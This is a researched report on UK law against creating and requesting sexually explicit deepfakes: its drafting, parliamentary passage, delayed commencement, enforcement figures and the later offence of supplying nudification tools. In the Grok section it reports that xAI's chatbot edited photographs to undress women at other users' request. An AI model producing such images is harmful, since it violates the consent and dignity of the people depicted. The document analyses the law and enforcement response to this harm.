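| Time limit for charges | Six months from the offence | Six months from when the prosecutor has enough evidence, and no more than three years from the offence |

The maximum prison sentence would rise to 51 weeks if a provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 came into force. Courts can also deprive offenders of the images and any device holding them. Owen had told peers that victims were traumatised again when abusers kept such images after a successful prosecution.

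A man puts a colleague's holiday photograph through a nudification tool, keeps the result for his own sexual pleasure and shows it to nobody. New clause 86 would have made this a crime, but prosecutors would have had to prove his sexual purpose, and he could only have been fined. Section 66E also makes it a crime, whatever his purpose, and he could go to prison.

Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a colleague for a laugh, has no sexual interest in it and never intends the colleague to find out. He would not have committed either offence in new clause 86. The prosecution could have argued that he was lying, but would have lost if the court thought his account might be true. Under section 66E, he is guilty unless he proves a reasonable excuse. Miller referred to people who make images for their friends, but the gap in the 2024 clause was narrower than that suggested, because showing friends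 the picture would already have been a sharing offence. The gap mattered most when the maker kept the image to himself or the police found it before he shared it.

According to McGlynn's briefing, a campaigner known as Jodie discovered that a man had posted her pictures and details on a deepfake forum, where a sexually explicit video of her was then made and shared. New clause 86 had no specific offence of asking someone else to make such a deepfake. The general law on encouraging or assisting crime would have applied to a request within England and Wales, but its reach was less certain if the person asked lived in a country where making the image was legal. When Lord Banner, a Conservative peer, raised this problem in December 2024, Ponsonby said it was too complex for him to elaborate.

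Browne thought ministers had misunderstood the issue. A drug importer who telephones Colombia to order cocaine commits a crime in Britain, he said, and Parliament could likewise punish the request without claiming authority over the person who received it. Section 66F takes this approach. It applies wherever the recipient is and whether or not anyone makes the image. It also covers posting a request for anyone to answer, accepting an offer to make an image, and asking for a particular detail to be included or left out.

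Section 127 of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 normally requires prosecutors to begin a summary-only case within six months of the offence. New clause 86 did not change this rule, so if a woman had learned that a former partner made a sexual deepfake of her 12 months earlier, he could no longer have been charged with making it. Under section 66H, the prosecutor has six months from the day sufficient evidence comes to light, provided that less than three years have passed since he made the image.

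Owen had asked for the time limit to start when the victim learned of the image, after the campaign group #NotYourPorn warned that women could lose their chance of justice without knowing it. Parliament's version helps a woman who finds out after a year, but not one who finds out after four, even if she goes to the police the same day.

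## How Labour revived the offence and what has happened since

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, but the first proposal to reach Parliament after the election came from a Conservative. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge introduced her private member's bill on 6 September 2024, as Westminster Brief's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]* records. It covered taking or digitally creating a sexually explicit image without consent, and soliciting someone else to create one. Private member's bills come from parliamentarians who are not ministers, and they seldom become law without government help in the Commons.

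Ministers did not offer that help. When peers debated the bill on 13 December, the justice minister, Lord Ponsonby, acknowledged "formidable support" for it, according to Parallel Parliament, but he did not back it. Someone from a victim support service who watched the debate described their "disbelief and anger" in the Revenge Porn Helpline's *If Not Now, When?* (2024).

### Why the government changed bills

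On 7 January 2025 ministers said in a written statement in Hansard that they would create the offence in the government's own Crime and Policing Bill, which they planned to introduce later that year. The same bill would bring back the offences of taking intimate images without consent and installing equipment to do so, which had also lapsed in 2024.

That plan lasted about two weeks. By 22 January, the date on the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) amendment paper, Ponsonby had tabled the offence as an addition to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which dealt mainly with data protection, digital identity and public registers. According to Parallel Parliament, he told peers on 28 January that ministers had changed the plan after consulting "stakeholders and colleagues" across the House. The purpose of the change was speed, according to Solicitors Journal's *New law strengthens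 protection for victims of sexually explicit deepfakes*.

The Data Bill was quicker, as it had already reached report stage in the Lords, while the Crime and Policing Bill did not become law until 29 April 2026. But Owen's rival amendment probably influenced ministers' decision to use it at least as much as the timetable did, because peers were likely to decide the question in the Data Bill even if ministers waited for the Crime and Policing Bill.

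### The votes and the prison sentence

On 5 February 2025, after Ponsonby had withdrawn his first version, the Lords agreed to consent-based offences of creating and requesting an image, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment 2 to Data (Use and Access) Bill including content moderation regulation*. Owen, supported by the Conservative front bench, argued that the government's text still did not go far enough. Peers defeated ministers twice over parts of the offence, once by 302 votes to 132, as reported in Northern Times' *Lords inflict two defeats on Government over new deepfake porn offence*.

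Owen's bill completed its Lords stages two days later. LBC's *Deepfake abuse crackdown a 'really important blow in battle against misogyny'* reported that the bill was unlikely to go further without government support, but that ministers had agreed to change the Data Bill based on her proposals.

The maximum penalty also rose before the bill became law. Ponsonby's January text, like new clause 86, allowed only an unlimited fine. According to Solicitors Journal, the later version allowed up to six months in custody, an unlimited fine or both, although only a magistrates' court could try the case. Making a deepfake would carry the same maximum prison term as the basic offence of sharing one.

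MPs made further changes, which the Lords began considering on 12 May, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Westminster Brief records that one supporter of the bill told the Commons the government had reached "a settled position with Baroness Owen". The Lords adopted the bill on 11 June and it received royal assent on 19 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

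### Law, but not yet in force

Section 138 would take effect only on a date that a minister set in commencement regulations, so creating a deepfake did not become a crime at royal assent.

Peers repeatedly asked when the section would come into effect. On 16 July 2025 the Ministry of Justice replied "in due course". In November Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, again gave no date but promised to commence it "as soon as practicable", taking into account any impact on the criminal justice system. Parallel Parliament published both answers.

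In its guidance, the government set out four main stages for bringing the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* into force, starting with technical provisions in August 2025. It did not mention the deepfake offences in its descriptions of those stages, but it said the list was incomplete.

### Grok and the January outcry

At the end of December 2025, women on the social network X found that other users had asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress them. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, could edit photographs. In *Grok deepfakes*, the campaigner Jess Davies (2026) recalls three days of watching her feed fill with posts from women who had found such images, and with abuse aimed at them. Users no longer needed a specialist nudification site, because a mainstream social network supplied the tool.

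Fortune (2026) reported that on 12 January 2026 Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, opened a formal investigation into X over sexualised deepfakes of women and children. The investigation concerned the company's duties, not the guilt of individual users. Ofcom must gather evidence and, if it finds a failure, issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one. According to the industry association techUK, X limited the image feature to paying subscribers, and Musk called the pressure an assault on free speech.

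Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told the Commons the same day that the government would bring the creation offence into force. She also promised to make it a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to act proactively against such content, and to ban nudification apps. Three days later Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, which brought section 138 into force on 6 February.

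Grok almost certainly prompted the timing. Davies-Jones cited "intense public concern in recent weeks" in her letter to the chair of the Commons Justice Committee, *Commencement of Offences Relating to the Creation of Deepfake Intimate Images* (2026). Another minister said the government was acting "as a matter of urgency", according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026).

### Whether the delay was necessary

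The government gave its fullest explanation for the delay on 19 January, after Davies-Jones had signed the regulations. According to Parallel Parliament, Levitt said in answer to a question that ministers bring such provisions into force by regulations to allow time to manage the effects on the criminal justice system and "operational preparedness". She added that the 21 days between signature and commencement were standard for new offences.

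Critics thought the government had been "dragging its heels", as the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) puts it. The dates support them, since ministers could not name a month in late November but signed the regulations three days after Kendall's announcement in January.

In the government's defence, police and courts do need some preparation for a new crime, if only a code under which to record it, and officials may have nearly finished that work by January. Most of the Act's main data protection changes, which the government had planned for about six months after royal assent, also took effect only on 5 February, a day before section 138. But a short criminal offence did not obviously need as long as an overhaul of data protection law, and Levitt named no specific task that had taken seven months.

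The creation offence does not apply to images made before 6 February 2026, so the delay meant that it did not cover the Grok images that caused the outcry. Users who shared those images might still have committed the sharing offence, and Ofcom's initial assessment was that Grok's output could amount to intimate image abuse under existing law. A user who made a fake in January and showed it to nobody committed neither offence.

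### Recorded offences, charges and convictions

As of early December 2026, no national figures for creating or requesting deepfakes under section 138 have come to light, and no reports of a charge or conviction for either offence have emerged. Some cases may have gone unreported, since many magistrates' court hearings take place without a journalist present.

The few local figures cover too short a period to show much. Cleveland Police (2026) said on 2 February that they held no information on creation cases since June 2025 because they had no specific crime type for deepfakes, but that they would have one from 6 February. In response to a request, West Midlands Police found no such crimes recorded up to 28 February, by which time the new offences had been in force for 23 days.

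| Offence recorded by West Midlands Police, July 2025 to February 2026 | Recorded | Charged or summonsed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image without consent | 86 | 6 |
| Sharing to cause distress or for sexual gratification | 459 | 3 |
| Threatening to share | 164 | 1 |
| Creating a purported intimate image (from 6 February) | 0 | 0 |
| Requesting one (from 6 February) | 0 | 0 |

Another 105 of the sharing and threat cases were still pending, so the number of charges may have risen. These cases include real photographs as well as deepfakes, and the force did not separate the two.

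National statistics have the same problem. In December 2025 an MP asked the Home Office how many reports of sexual deepfakes the police had recorded in each of the previous three years. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Sarah Jones, pointed to figures for threats to share intimate images. These do not identify deepfakes, so they cannot show how many people reported one.

The best evidence on how police handle intimate image abuse comes from the domestic abuse charity Refuge, whose researcher Fflur Jones collected figures from 25 forces in England and Wales for *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*. Between July 2021 and February 2026, those forces recorded 21,905 offences, of which 1,047 (4.8%) led to a charge or summons. The annual rate fell from 5.8% in the year to June 2022 to 4.5% in the year to June 2025, because recorded offences rose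 while charges stayed flat.

Nearly all of that period came before the creation offence, so the figures cover sharing and threats. They are still discouraging for the new offence, because sharing an image involves a recipient and often a trail of messages, while someone who makes one and keeps it may leave evidence only on his own devices and in the records of the service he used.

When the NPCC, which represents chief police officers, announced an online reporting service in February 2026, it expected the new law and growing awareness to lead more people to report. The Revenge Porn Helpline's caseload had already grown from 521 incidents in 2015 to 22,264 in 2024, although most of that growth came before the law on creating sexual deepfakes changed.

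### What obstructs investigations

By the end of September 2026, police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several Grok cases, including one involving Jess Davies. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) attributes this to anonymous accounts, suspects overseas and difficulty getting information from X. Victims said requests to the company had gone unanswered. The images from the original outcry are not evidence that the creation offence has failed, because users made them before it was in force. But the same obstacles would affect a new case in which an anonymous user asked a foreign company's chatbot for a fake nude.

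Suppose that happened in March 2026 and the police had only a username. They would need the company to supply an email address, phone number or connection record, which they would then have to link to a person. If that person lived abroad, prosecutors would have little reason to spend heavily on bringing him to Britain for a summary-only offence with a maximum sentence of six months in prison.

The extended time limit helps with slow replies, because a company that took a year to answer would not by itself end the case.

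When the suspect is a former partner, police usually know his name, so identifying him is not the main difficulty. In the Refuge figures, 56% of all recorded offences ended without a charge even though police had identified a suspect. In just over half of those cases, the victim withdrew or could not support the investigation. Jones suggests that dismissive officers, fear of reprisals and anxiety about police viewing the images contribute to this, but the figures do not measure how much each matters.

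A further 5,417 offences, about a quarter of the total, stalled because of problems with evidence, even though the police had a suspect and the victim supported the case. Refuge's caseworkers report that victims often do not have the images, while officers can be slow to take the suspect's devices. Some officers have first invited the suspect to a voluntary interview, which gives him time to delete what is on his phone. If he shared an image, a recipient may still have a copy, but if he showed it to nobody, deleting it could destroy most of the prosecution's evidence.

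Refuge says some police have also returned a suspect's device without wiping it and only advised him not to share the images again. Courts can take images and devices only after a conviction. Redrafting the offence would not fix these problems of police practice. Police Professional's *Closing the intimate image abuse gap* (2026) also questions whether forces have the investigative skills that such cases require.

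### The offence of supplying nudification tools

Prosecuting individual makers does little about the businesses that supply their tools. On 23 February 2026 ministers tabled a further offence as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, according to the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026). Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "generator of purported intimate images". The section has been in force since 29 June 2026. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, compared with six months for using such a tool to create an image.

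The definition covers programs and online services. Prosecutors do not have to prove what the supplier intended, only that a reasonable person would consider that he had made or supplied the tool for that use. The operator of a website that advertises "clothes removal" could not escape liability by claiming that it was a joke. The supplier has a defence if he proves that he took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the subject's consent. Separate defences cover law enforcement, the intelligence services and Ofcom's online safety work.

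General image generators are a harder case. A chatbot that can undress people in images may have been built to draw cartoons and edit holiday photographs, and its supplier could argue that a reasonable person would not regard it as a nudification tool. Because the test takes account of all the circumstances, prosecutors might answer that the supplier knew how people were using the chatbot and kept supplying it. Courts will have to decide when that argument succeeds.

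The offence applies to British nationals and British companies acting abroad, and directors who consent to a company's crime can also be guilty. Foreign operators with no staff or assets in Britain will be harder to prosecute. The same Act requires companies to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of being notified, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Removal may matter more to some victims than a prosecution. The End Violence Against Women Coalition, which campaigned for rapid removal, said many women did not want a criminal case but "desperately want the images gone".

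The Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), a ten-page guide for police, on 15 October, more than three months after the offence took effect. Ministers brought this offence into force two months after royal assent without waiting for the guidance, which makes it harder to accept that preparation alone delayed section 138 for seven months.

### The review of the reasonable-excuse defence

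The review that Owen secured is due by early February 2028. Davies-Jones also promised in January 2026 to keep the offences under "close and ongoing review", but set no deadline.

If few defendants have stood trial by the time of the review, ministers could report that hardly anyone had used the defence without showing whether it was too generous. Magistrates rarely publish written reasons, and some suspects may offer an excuse that persuades the police to drop the case before it reaches court. To find out how the defence works, ministers would have to ask police and prosecutors about the cases they dropped as well as those that went to court.
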